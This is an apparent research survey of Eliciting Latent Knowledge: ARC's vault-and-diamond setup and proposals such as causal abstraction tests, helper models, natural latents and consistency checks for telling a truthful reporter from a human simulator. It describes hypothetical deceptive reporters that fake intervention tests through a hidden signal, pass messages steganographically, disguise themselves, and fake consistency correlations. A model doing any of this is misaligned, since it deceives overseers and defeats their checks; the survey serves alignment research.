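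Training the predictor to use a smoother description doesn't obviously solve this. One could require the observations, or the way the world develops over time, to depend continuously on the latent state. But small changes in the world can also have abrupt effects. With slightly more momentum, a ball may clear a ledge and end up somewhere completely different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that reliably makes the translator more continuous than the human simulator. Measuring the change in human terms would avoid the problem with sentences, but it requires knowing the true positions of things in each state, which is what the reporter is supposed to supply.

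### Changing the state and rerunning the predictor

So far, the proposals have only observed what a reporter reads. Abram Demski's winning entry also changes it. In ARC's account, the test works like this:

1. Take a case and let the labeler question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question q and a different answer a, either at random or at the labeler's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter answer a.
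4. Recompute everything downstream of the change.
5. Put other questions to the reporter about the new state, and ask the labeler whether its answers are plausible.

Suppose a robber walks in at noon, in full view, and takes the diamond at five past. The experimenter looks for the smallest change inside the predictor that makes the reporter say nobody came in. For a direct translator, this means removing the robber from the predictor's representation of the vault at noon. When the predictor recomputes the following minutes, nobody takes the diamond, so the reporter's other answers are consistent with nobody having come in. For a simple human simulator, the smallest change might be to erase the robber from the noon footage. The predictor computes the footage last, so this edit changes nothing else, and the diamond still disappears at five past. The reporter now describes a diamond disappearing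 by itself from an empty room, which the labeler should find implausible.

The Alignment Research Center sees two obstacles. The first is that making the right change is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, and a predictor that stores facts in unpredictable places has no such sets. The second is that, without these sets, the experimenter has to settle for something like the change that alters the fewest activations, and a reporter can then fake the whole procedure.

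The fake reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the labeler. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose nobody came in at noon", and answers as the labeler would if she had seen the original footage and been asked to imagine that. Writing a message in the signal is now the smallest change that alters the reporter's answer, since it takes far fewer edits than removing a robber from z. The search therefore finds this change, and the labeler approves of every answer because each is what she would have said herself.

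A fake like this is more complicated than an ordinary human simulator because it has to model how the labeler reasons about hypothetical cases, but it may still be simpler than translation when translation is complex enough. The last step of the test uses the labeler's verdicts, so a labeler with different ideas about cause and effect would approve different answers, and the fake reporter fitted to her would give those answers. Forbidding changes to the signal might not help for long, because training could settle on a signal somewhere else.

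### Replacing the labeler's judgment with an algorithm

Research on causal abstraction offers a way to remove those verdicts. It compares a detailed system, such as a neural network, with a simpler algorithm that someone has written down, and the algorithm determines what should happen after each change. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

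τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system (the network) and H is the algorithm. Run computes all of a model's variables, i is a change to L, ω(i) is the corresponding change to H, and τ translates states of L into states of H. Applying i to L, running L and translating the result with τ must give the same state as applying ω(i) to H and running H.

In the vault example, L would be the predictor and H would be a causal model in the labeler's terms, with variables for the robber, the diamond and the camera. The direct translator would serve as τ. The test would still use the labeler's concepts and her account of what causes what, but not her judgment of each answer.

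*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the condition alone does not specify where in L each variable of H is located. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of H to have its own block of variables in L, with no overlap between blocks. This requirement seems to exclude the plain human simulator, which infers the robber, the diamond and the state of the camera from the same footage. It excludes simulators of every labeler who reasons that way, so the exclusion would not depend on whose opinions the reporter copies.

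Neural networks rarely keep their variables in separate blocks of neurons, though. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find those intermediate results in any groups of neurons, but found them after rotating the space of activations, which describes the same activations in new coordinates. Researchers therefore usually allow a translation of the activations, called an alignment map, before looking for the blocks.

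### When the translation may be arbitrarily complicated

The question is then which translations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, an alignment exists between any neural network and any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem assumes that:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text.
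- The activations in every layer are enough to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the conditions on layers allow the map to work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, and it can always find activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The third condition can fail in theory, but existing language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

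Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps too. The measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For each swap, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies the part that supposedly holds some variable from one run into the other.

On the task with two pairs of objects, maps restricted to rotations and reflections were much less accurate in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which had looked like evidence of where the network stores the two results. Flexible non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, and over 80% accurate even in an untrained network with random parameters.

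In another experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The researchers used openly available Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but alignments with an algorithm for it reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though untrained models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. With the largest model, the restricted maps approached perfect accuracy only after full training.

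These results are not directly about reporters, but the theorem poses a problem in the vault example. Suppose two small algorithms forecast the same footage, and each has a variable called "diamond in the room". In one, the variable turns off when the robber takes the diamond, while in the other it stays on as long as the camera shows a diamond. If the theorem's conditions hold, the predictor can be aligned with either algorithm. A causal test that allows any translation would therefore accept both the correct description and the labeler's mistaken one.

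Limiting the translation's complexity would prevent false alignments, but ELK is hardest when the right translation is complicated. A strict limit might then exclude the direct translator, and one loose enough to allow it might also allow false alignments. The researchers found no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

They suggest looking at generalization. When they trained a map on some people's names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorized its training data. This check could expose a lookup table, but it is less useful against a human simulator, which applies one consistent rule and will do equally well on new cases as long as the labeler is right about them. Exposing the simulator would take cases that the labeler gets wrong, and nobody has labels for those.

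### Passing with a simple translation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that, if the rules for matching states are loose enough, a physical system implements computations that nobody would attribute to it. Geiger and colleagues reply that whether a system implements a computation is always relative to which translations between the two are allowed, and that this choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, especially on whether the explanation helps with prediction and generalization. They report that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable in a trained large language model that needed a non-linear map. If that were true of predictors in general, engineers could allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it.

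Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that this would not be enough. In their example, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and also records the subject's gender, which has no effect on the verb. The experimenter tests a false algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A linear map can combine the direction in the model's activations that records gender with the one that controls the verb's number. Copying the combined quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model favor a plural verb, as the false algorithm predicts. The researchers call this a parasite feature.

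Their theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists. The inputs must fall into two groups at least 2δ_disc apart along one direction, and the output must change when the state passes a threshold δ_steer along another. The map turns differences along the separating direction into movement along the steering direction, multiplied by some factor k. This factor has to be large enough to push any state past the threshold when the swap is between groups, and small enough to leave the output alone when the swap is within a group. If ε_max is the furthest that any state already lies along the steering direction, ε_gap the smallest distance from a state to the threshold, and ε_spread the largest spread within a group, a suitable k exists when

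ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

So tightly clustered groups make a parasite easier to construct. The condition doesn't require the two directions to be related in the model's normal operation.

Sutter and colleagues found the gender parasite in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found a parasite for a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers by keeping track of whether to carry a one. Copying the supposed carry variable from "18 and 11" into "27 and 64" changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the team removed the two dimensions it had found with the map, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, give or take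 0.13. The model seems to barely need those two dimensions for addition, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It may also still keep track of the carry somewhere else, in a non-linear form.

With the parasite, as with the fake reporter's signal, a change gives the right results through a route the system doesn't normally use. Researchers had already disagreed about whether using such a route is always a fault. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues argued that tests of this kind can create illusions by using directions that normally have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions doesn't by itself make an explanation unfaithful. *Parasite Features* attributes the fault to joining two causally unrelated directions.

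The researchers detect parasites partly by moving the model's state to every point in the two-dimensional space the map found and recording the output. With a genuine feature for number agreement, each ordinary input already lies in the region that produces its output. With the two parasites, ordinary inputs lie together in a neutral region, and only artificial changes move them out of it. This check doesn't require anyone to judge individual cases, but someone still has to decide whether the two directions are unrelated, and the paper defines "unrelated" only informally. Any English speaker can decide this for gender and verb number, but the vault's owner may have no idea whether a strange pattern in z has anything to do with her diamond.

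## Testing a reporter on other learners

Someone other than the vault's owner might be better placed to judge a reporter. If people understand different things, Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting labels from many of them, with each person labeling the cases they understand. This improves the labels, but a bad reporter can then simulate the whole group. An extra learner helps only if it does more than give another opinion about the diamond. Another option is to look for concepts that every learner would need, instead of relying on particular learners.

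### Rewarding answers that help another AI

The Alignment Research Center lists 16 prize-winning entries in its contest that add a second AI, more than in all the other prize-winning families combined. This auxiliary model, or helper, uses the reporter's answers to do a task, and the reporter is rewarded if the answers help. Usually the task is to guess the predictor's activations, but in other versions the helper predicts future observations or acts in the physical world, such as by tampering with sensors or defending them. The helper may get only a few answers, or it may question the reporter until it has a complete picture of the scene as a person would understand it.

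The reward can be written as

U(r) = (helper's error without answers) − (helper's error with answers from r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diamond is gone in 5% of the states that produce a given piece of footage, and that 200 activations have different values depending on whether it is there. A helper that sees the footage and always guesses the more common values gets all 200 wrong in 5% of cases, an average of 10 errors. With the direct translator's answer, the helper makes no errors. The human simulator answers "yes" every time, so the helper still averages 10. The translator therefore earns a reward of 10 and the simulator earns 0, although they score the same on the labels.

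A reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed is harder to exclude. Its answers depend on the state, so in principle they contain information about the activations, but a helper with limited computing power may be unable to extract it. The reward therefore measures how much information the helper, as the learner, can use. ARC finds the proposal most plausible when the helper's computing power is limited.

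The helper's task determines which facts the reward covers. Once a hacked camera plays a fixed recording, a report of the hack improves a helper's predictions of the footage, but a report that the diamond is gone does not. If the helper instead guesses the predictor's activations, the reward covers more, since the predictor's latent state may also record the theft. It still covers only what the predictor represents.

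### A bottleneck of questions and answers

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a design that builds the reporter into the prediction process:

1. The first part of the system watches the beginning of a video and works out what is going on.
2. The second part, the decoder, can't see the result. It has to ask questions about it in ordinary language and use the reporter's answers.
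3. From those answers, the decoder predicts the rest of the video.

The whole system is trained to make accurate predictions. The decoder learns which questions to ask through reinforcement learning, which makes successful choices more likely. The reporter is also trained on questions that people have answered, to keep its language natural.

The entrants argue that a human simulator would waste most of what the first part has worked out, because it passes on only what a person would conclude from the footage. The direct translator passes on everything that human concepts can express. If predicting some training videos requires a better understanding than people have, the decoder will do worse with the simulator than with the translator. The finished system takes no actions itself, but people could consult its reporter while they search for a good plan.

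The decoder might avoid the bottleneck by asking what the input was. A human simulator can describe the footage well, and the decoder could then reason from that description in its own terms. To prevent this, the entrants suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers. They also suggested training another model to recognize questions and answers unlike human ones, and penalizing those.

These penalties may make the predictions less accurate. The drop in accuracy is small if a short summary in human terms is enough, for example that the diamond is in the room. It could be large if the best predictions depend on facts that people have no words for, and a developer who left out the bottleneck would then have the better predictor. ARC wants a method that doesn't reduce accuracy, so it usually keeps the predictor as it is and changes only how the reporter is trained.

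### Information outside the meaning of the answers

The helper and the reporter both do better when the helper succeeds at its task, even if its success has nothing to do with what the answers mean. Training them together may therefore produce a private code, in which some feature of an answer conveys information about the predictor's state to the helper but not to a person reading the answer in the ordinary way. This is a form of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking ones.

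A reporter can carry a message in its choice of wording, because many wordings express the same fact, or in its answers to questions that the labeler can't settle. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions of the second kind, and the true answer to each is "no" 90% of the time. True answers then carry less information than arbitrary ones can, about 0.47 bits each (9.4 in total) compared with one bit each (20 in total), and the labeler has no grounds for marking any of the arbitrary answers wrong. The Alignment Research Center adds that arbitrary conventions, unlike a naive random seed, are easy to compute. It considers such channels almost always available, so it gave only honorable mentions to entries that they could defeat.

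The winning entries tried to close the channels in two main ways. They limited everything in an answer except its meaning, for instance by asking questions with few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. Hidden communication then takes much more computation, because the reporter has to find a complete story that the labeler would consider possible and that also encodes the message.

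ARC's remaining counterexample is a reporter that can find such stories with little computation. The labeler's beliefs leave many possible worlds open, and the reporter picks one according to the information it needs to pass to the helper. For example, it might invent events on the dark side of the moon, which don't affect the answer to any other question. Experimenters can avoid questions unrelated to the task, but when tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering has occurred. An arbitrary answer about tampering can carry more information than a true one, so the reward might favor a reporter that uses its answer to the most important question in the vault as a signal to the helper.

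ARC isn't sure a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. It considers the case a substantial extra pessimistic assumption, so it gave these entries prizes.

Some participants wanted to use several helpers or pass answers along a chain of models, since separately trained pairs would probably develop different conventions. But if all the models train together, they may converge on one convention. A stricter test would give the answers to a new helper that had never trained with the reporter. If the new helper is allowed to train on the answers, it can learn the convention. Otherwise, it needs an existing way to relate a sentence like "the diamond is gone" to the predictor's activations, which requires the translation between human concepts and the predictor's that ELK was supposed to provide.

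### Penalizing help in predicting people

Other entrants proposed almost the reverse, penalizing a reporter if it helps another model predict the labeler. A human simulator ought to help with this because it contains a description of the labeler and does much of the reasoning she would do.

Another model could read the reporter's activations and try to predict what the labeler will do. Experimenters could also measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts the labeler well, or compare its structure with that of a known simulator. In one version, they first train a model as a human simulator, then train a detector to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. They train the reporter to make the detector fail.

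The direct translator also helps to predict the labeler, because its true answers match hers whenever she is right. The penalty must therefore target information that a good reporter doesn't need. As examples, the Alignment Research Center mentions the labeler's answers in cases where she is unsure, which the training set leaves out, and her estimates of her own uncertainty.

The objection is that training could produce a disguised simulator, as it could if reporters were penalized for being easy to adapt to other predictors. In the extreme case, the disguise would be indistinguishability obfuscation, which ARC says many people consider plausible. This would make the reporter useless for essentially anything except answering questions. Simpler disguises would be enough to defeat the actual proposals.

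Suppose that a human simulator takes 5 million bits, that disguising it makes it 10 times larger, and that the direct translator takes 200 million bits. The disguised simulator is then a quarter of the translator's size, and it doesn't help the other model predict people. Training wouldn't otherwise favor disguising a simulator, but this penalty rewards it. The disguised simulator is smaller than the translator only if simulation takes far fewer bits than translation, which is the same assumption that makes a plain complexity penalty fail.

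### What changes when the helper changes

A helper that guesses activations removes part of the labeler's influence, because the correct guesses are facts about the predictor that her mistakes can't change. But the result now depends on the helper. In the following table, every helper has already seen the footage and there is no hidden convention.

| What the helper can do | Human simulator | Random-seed reporter | Direct translator |
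|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to connect any answer with the activations | No help | No help | No help |
| Enough to use a true answer | No help | No help | Helps |
| Enough to work out which states would produce an arbitrary choice | No help | Helps | Helps |

Only a helper in the middle row picks out the translator. In the last row, the random-seed reporter may even score best, because arbitrary answers can carry more information than true ones. Engineers would have to keep the helper's ability between two thresholds, which may change when the predictor changes.

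These designs still rely on the labeler's answers, or on a model of how people talk, to keep the reporter's answers in human language. The penalty on predicting people depends on the labeler even more, because a reporter that simulates one labeler might pass if the test compares it with another labeler who reasons quite differently.

Another suggestion was to have the large model train a small one to do the same tasks, though ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered this idea. The small model would be clearly less intelligent than the human supervisors, so imitating their reasoning should be difficult, while passing on compressed translations might be easier. Whether this works depends on the supervisors, because a small model could easily imitate someone who believes whatever the camera shows.

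Adding a learner makes the labeler's verdicts matter less and the helper's abilities, task and history with the reporter matter more. This may still be progress, because engineers can control a helper's training much better than they can control what a person fails to notice.

### Concepts that many learners would share

The alternative is to find concepts that aren't specific to one learner. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses trees as an example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but it doesn't identify which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees with one neuron or one direction in their activations.

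According to Wentworth, "tree" summarizes the information that matters at a distance. Noise wipes out information about a molecule's exact position before that position can affect anything far away, but the tree's height and kind still matter. A learner that can't keep track of every molecule therefore saves effort by using the summary, which he calls a natural abstraction. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of this research, states the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

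Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to several signs that learners converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers also find recognizable human concepts inside neural networks, and can graft parts of different networks together. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, since those networks learned largely from photographs, text and code that people made, which may be why they converge.

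If the hypothesis held for the vault, translation might be short enough for an ordinary complexity penalty to find. Christiano and colleagues agree that a question is relatively easy when a single neuron determines the answer. Even then, they would worry about picking a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", though its connections to other neurons might reveal the mistake. But when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, a reporter can practically create the structure that researchers hope to find.

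### When one learner's concept determines another's

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice's latent is guaranteed, rather than just likely, to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

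Two conditions matter. The first, mediation, requires a latent Λ to account for everything that connects the observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The second condition, redundancy, requires each observable to be enough by itself to determine the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, any of several small patches in a photograph can show the color of a bicycle. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent.

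The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

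If Alice's latent and Bob's both mediate between X₁ and X₂, hers is guaranteed to be a function of his if and only if hers is also redundant, and therefore natural. Redundancy is sufficient by the theorem. It is also necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice must be able to compute hers from either observable alone. Her latent must also mediate, because otherwise it could be a constant, which is a function of anything and tells her nothing.

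Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more in practice. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, measured in bits, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either observable. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ.

### A coin in two batches of flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which here is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

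If she knows the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately, as 0 and 0.058, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

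A rough check gives a result of about the same size. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she is seriously unsure of the median only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the median then gives her roughly 1 bit of information, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

Now suppose Bob thinks in exact biases while Alice has only two categories, "heads-coin" and "tails-coin". Bob's concept nearly determines hers, although he may never have used her categories. Her concept doesn't determine his, because a heads-coin might land heads 55% or 95% of the time. It also doesn't mediate between the batches, because even when Alice knows a coin is a heads-coin, 950 heads in the first batch suggest about 950 in the second. Her concept doesn't need to mediate if she only wants to translate Bob's terms into her own. A direct translator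 works in the same direction, from the predictor's terms into the labeler's.

### Both the diamond and the belief can be natural

If the labeler's concept of a diamond is redundant over two observables, and the predictor's latent state mediates between them, then that state determines whether the diamond is there. This conclusion doesn't depend on her verdicts on particular cases, and it would be the same for anyone else with her concept. But these assumptions are hard to satisfy for the vault.

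ELK matters because the predictor foresees things that the labeler doesn't, while the theorem assumes that the two give the same probabilities to the chosen observables. A reply in the comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorems aren't always robust when this agreement is only approximate, though another version of them is. The comments also raise the problem that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, even approximately.

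Suppose the diamond is gone in 1% of cases, and two camera views show it in place every time. The uncertainty about the diamond is 0.08 bits before looking and still 0.08 bits after looking at either view. With an error of 0.08 bits for each view, the theorem's bound is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits. This is twice the initial uncertainty, so the bound guarantees nothing. An error averaged over all cases can be tiny because theft is rare, even though the translation fails in every theft.

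Even an exact guarantee leaves the size of the translation open, so the human simulator could still be simpler.

Suppose all these difficulties went away. A weight sensor under the pedestal and a laser pointed at the stone might each reveal whether the diamond is there, and their readings might have no other connection. "The diamond is there" would then be a natural latent over the two readings. The labeler might also phone her insurer and write in a logbook. If the call and the logbook entry each reveal what she believes and have nothing else in common, "she believes the diamond is there" is a natural latent over them. If a predictor's latent state mediates between the two readings, and also between the call and the entry, it must determine both whether the diamond is there and whether she believes it is.

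The theorem guarantees that both are translatable, but it doesn't determine which of the two questions a reporter has learned to answer. Two natural latents over the same pair of observables must contain the same information, so specifying the pair would remove the ambiguity. Labels don't specify it, because all four observations point to the same answer whenever the labeler is right.

Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have solved this. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but add that the agents would "still need to do the hard work" of figuring out which word refers to which latent. Children somehow manage this, and don't usually take "dog" to mean "whatever my mother thinks is a dog", but the theorem doesn't explain why.

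Wentworth had considered a similar ambiguity in *Alignment By Default*, with human values in place of the diamond. Training data about what people want can fit both their values and the process that collected the data. He hoped a system might use its existing concept of human values as a shortcut, if the data were good enough to point to that concept but too noisy for the system to learn the collection process. He warned that there might be no data that met both conditions. Even assuming the system had a simple representation of human values, he gave this route a 10–20% chance of working. A reader objected that a good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and that these would match the data better. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the route to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis held.

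Natural abstractions may do better at separating a real diamond from a picture of one. Suppose the diamond might have a tiny flaw that would be visible in the early footage. Seeing the flaw should change what the predictor predicts for the later footage if that footage shows the same diamond, but not if a robber has put up a screen showing a different one. With the screen, the predictor's probabilities would indicate two separate objects, without anyone having to spot the difference on the video. No one has yet worked out how to separate the diamond from the walls and the lighting in such an analysis, because the available mathematics produces one summary with everything mixed together. And if the screen replayed the vault's own earlier footage, it would reproduce the flaw, so the analysis would treat the real diamond and its picture as the same object.

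## Checking consistency, and asking what explains it

An experimenter can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The human simulator works out each answer from one piece of footage, so nothing ensures that its answers about different nights fit together. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nights with nearly identical actions and footage, except that the tampering is obvious on only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only on that night, the labeler has reason to suspect that it reports tampering only when she could have spotted it herself.

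She can also look for odd correlations in the answers over many nights. The simulator relies on two models of the world, the predictor's to forecast the footage and the labeler's to interpret it. Where the two models disagree, the simulator's answers can show correlations that neither model would produce alone.

### A correlation that exposes the simulator

In ARC's example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a certain range of inputs, the vault stops him 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

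We can restrict attention to plans with some innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. These reads can corrupt neighboring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor's model includes this mechanism. The labeler can see that a plan has X but doesn't know what X does.

| Given X | Predictor | Labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 1% |
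| Successful defense | 1% | 1% |
| Diamond looks safe | about 50% | about 2% |

To find the human simulator's overall figures, average its answers over many states sampled from the predictor:

1. In half of the states the diamond visibly disappears, and the simulator reports neither tampering nor a safe diamond.
2. In the other half the diamond looks safe. The labeler has two explanations for this, which she considered equally likely beforehand, so she gives each a probability of about 50%.
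3. The simulator therefore reports tampering with an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and a safe diamond with the same probability.
4. If the labeler treats the two events as independent, she expects both in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of all cases. That is 0.01/2 = 0.5% of the cases in which the diamond looks safe. The simulator reports both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%.
5. Two independent events with probabilities of 25% would occur together 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time.

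Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% instead of 0.25% for the fourth step, apparently because they left out the last multiplication. Either figure is far below 6%. In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond are almost mutually exclusive, because once the labeler has one explanation for the footage, she doesn't need the other.

The direct translator reports 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defense and 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5% for both, so the two events are independent in its reports. They might not be independent in a real vault, for instance if the system had the resources for only one of them. Even then, the simulator would report a stronger negative correlation than the translator.

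A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let a and b be the labeler's probabilities for tampering and a successful defense, given X. Let s_H be her probability that the diamond looks safe, and s_A the predictor's. The simulator reports the two events with probabilities a·s_A/s_H and b·s_A/s_H, and both together with probability ab·s_A/s_H. Dividing the last figure by the product of the other two leaves

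P(both) / [P(tampering) · P(safe)] = s_H / s_A

Here the ratio is 2/50 = 0.04, so the simulator reports both events together 1/25 as often as it would if they were independent. If the labeler expected safe-looking footage more often than the predictor did, the ratio would be above 1 and the correlation positive. An experimenter can tell which case applies by running the predictor on random inputs with feature X, and then penalize the correlation that a simulator would show.

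The check works only if the labeler is wrong about how often the diamond will look safe. Suppose a different labeler believes that feature X helps the vault's defense, and puts a successful defense at 49% and tampering at 1%. She has the two probabilities backwards, but she expects safe-looking footage as often as the predictor does. The ratio is then 1, and her simulator passes with 1% for tampering, 49% for a safe diamond and 0.49% for both. So the result can still depend on who the labeler is, even though the check uses her general expectations rather than her verdicts about particular nights.

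### Why consistent false answers might be expensive

A reporter can easily fake one correlation. The hope is that faking all the correlations a labeler might examine would take more computation than telling the truth, so that a penalty on computing time would favor the translator.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in the theory of computation. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the claim (polynomial space). It can therefore convince the verifier only of claims that a computation with that much memory could have checked.

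Two provers who cannot communicate, like suspects in separate rooms, must each answer without knowing what the verifier has asked the other. To get away with a false claim, they need a story that stays consistent whatever the questions are, and finding one is generally impossible even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore their best strategy for a much larger class of claims than it is for a single prover.

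A reporter answering about many inputs is in a similar position. When it answers about one night, it doesn't know which other nights the labeler will compare it with, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. But in the mathematical result, the verifier has questions that reliably expose a false story, and nobody has found such questions for the vault.

### A reporter that aims to look consistent

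A bad reporter could try to pass the checks. In ARC's sketch, it starts from the labeler's probabilities, as a human simulator does. It then searches for a feature of the current plan and two other properties that simulation would make suspiciously correlated. It shifts its probabilities to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage, and repeats this for as many combinations as it needs.

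For plans with the memory feature, such a reporter could report a 29.3% probability of tampering, a 29.3% probability that the diamond is safe, and an 8.6% probability of both. The diamond then looks safe in 29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6 = 50% of cases, as the predictor forecasts. The two events also appear independent, since 0.293 × 0.293 ≈ 0.086. But tampering actually happens 49% of the time and a successful defense 1%.

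The reporter could even seem more consistent than the translator if it shifted its probabilities further, because the translator's true answers conflict with the labeler's false beliefs. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out the whole approach.

They suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, people often face several consistent stories and choose among them partly by preferring simple models that have worked before.

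Cheating also has to take little computation. Most of it depends only on the labeler's model, which is small compared with a very large predictor. But finding out in which direction the labeler is wrong about the footage seems to require running the predictor many times.

The reporter could avoid this by using an intermediate model that is somewhat better than the labeler's. Suppose the labeler's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 as much compute as one run of the predictor. The mistakes that the intermediate model finds in the labeler's model are probably real, so the reporter can use them to decide which correlations to fake.

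This counterexample is weaker than most of ARC's. Christiano and colleagues say the argument is far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage in computing time.

They also describe two ways to use a smaller advantage. If translation saves enough work, the best-scoring bad reporter might translate internally and add its own shortcuts. People with AI help could then try to score well in the same way, using a translator and shortcuts found by search. To get true answers, they would use the translator without the shortcuts. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force bad reporters to translate internally.

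The other way is to use consistency to make the translator smaller. If the predictor represents everything in terms of quarks, a full definition of "diamond" may be very long. The reporter could instead specify that a diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard and sparkly and comes from the earth's mantle. Training would then find an arrangement that fits these facts. But a search for any consistent reporter will also find the human simulator, unless the specification excludes it, and ARC doesn't know whether a simple specification could do that.

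### Why each reporter is consistent

Both reporters may satisfy the labeler's expectations, but in different ways. People expect a dropped object to fall, for example. A good predictor must have some internal structure that produces this regularity, and the direct translator's answers show the regularity because they reveal that structure. The human simulator gets the same regularity by searching for a story that fits the footage and in which objects fall. It finds one because the footage contains the correlations the labeler expects.

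In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about using this difference than about any other approach to ELK. They admitted the idea was vague, since they couldn't say exactly what a "reason" for consistency was.

The working answer was that a reason is a way of verifying that a model is probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the model on many inputs and check, but there is often a much shorter one. Suppose one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes and another whether it is there after 11, with a strong positive connection from the first to the second. That connection explains why the diamond rarely vanishes between those times in the reporter's answers, and finding it doesn't require running the whole model. The explanation may also depend on how active the neurons usually are, and someone would have to verify that too.

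ARC wanted to train reporters together with reasons for their consistency, and suggested three ways of scoring the reasons.

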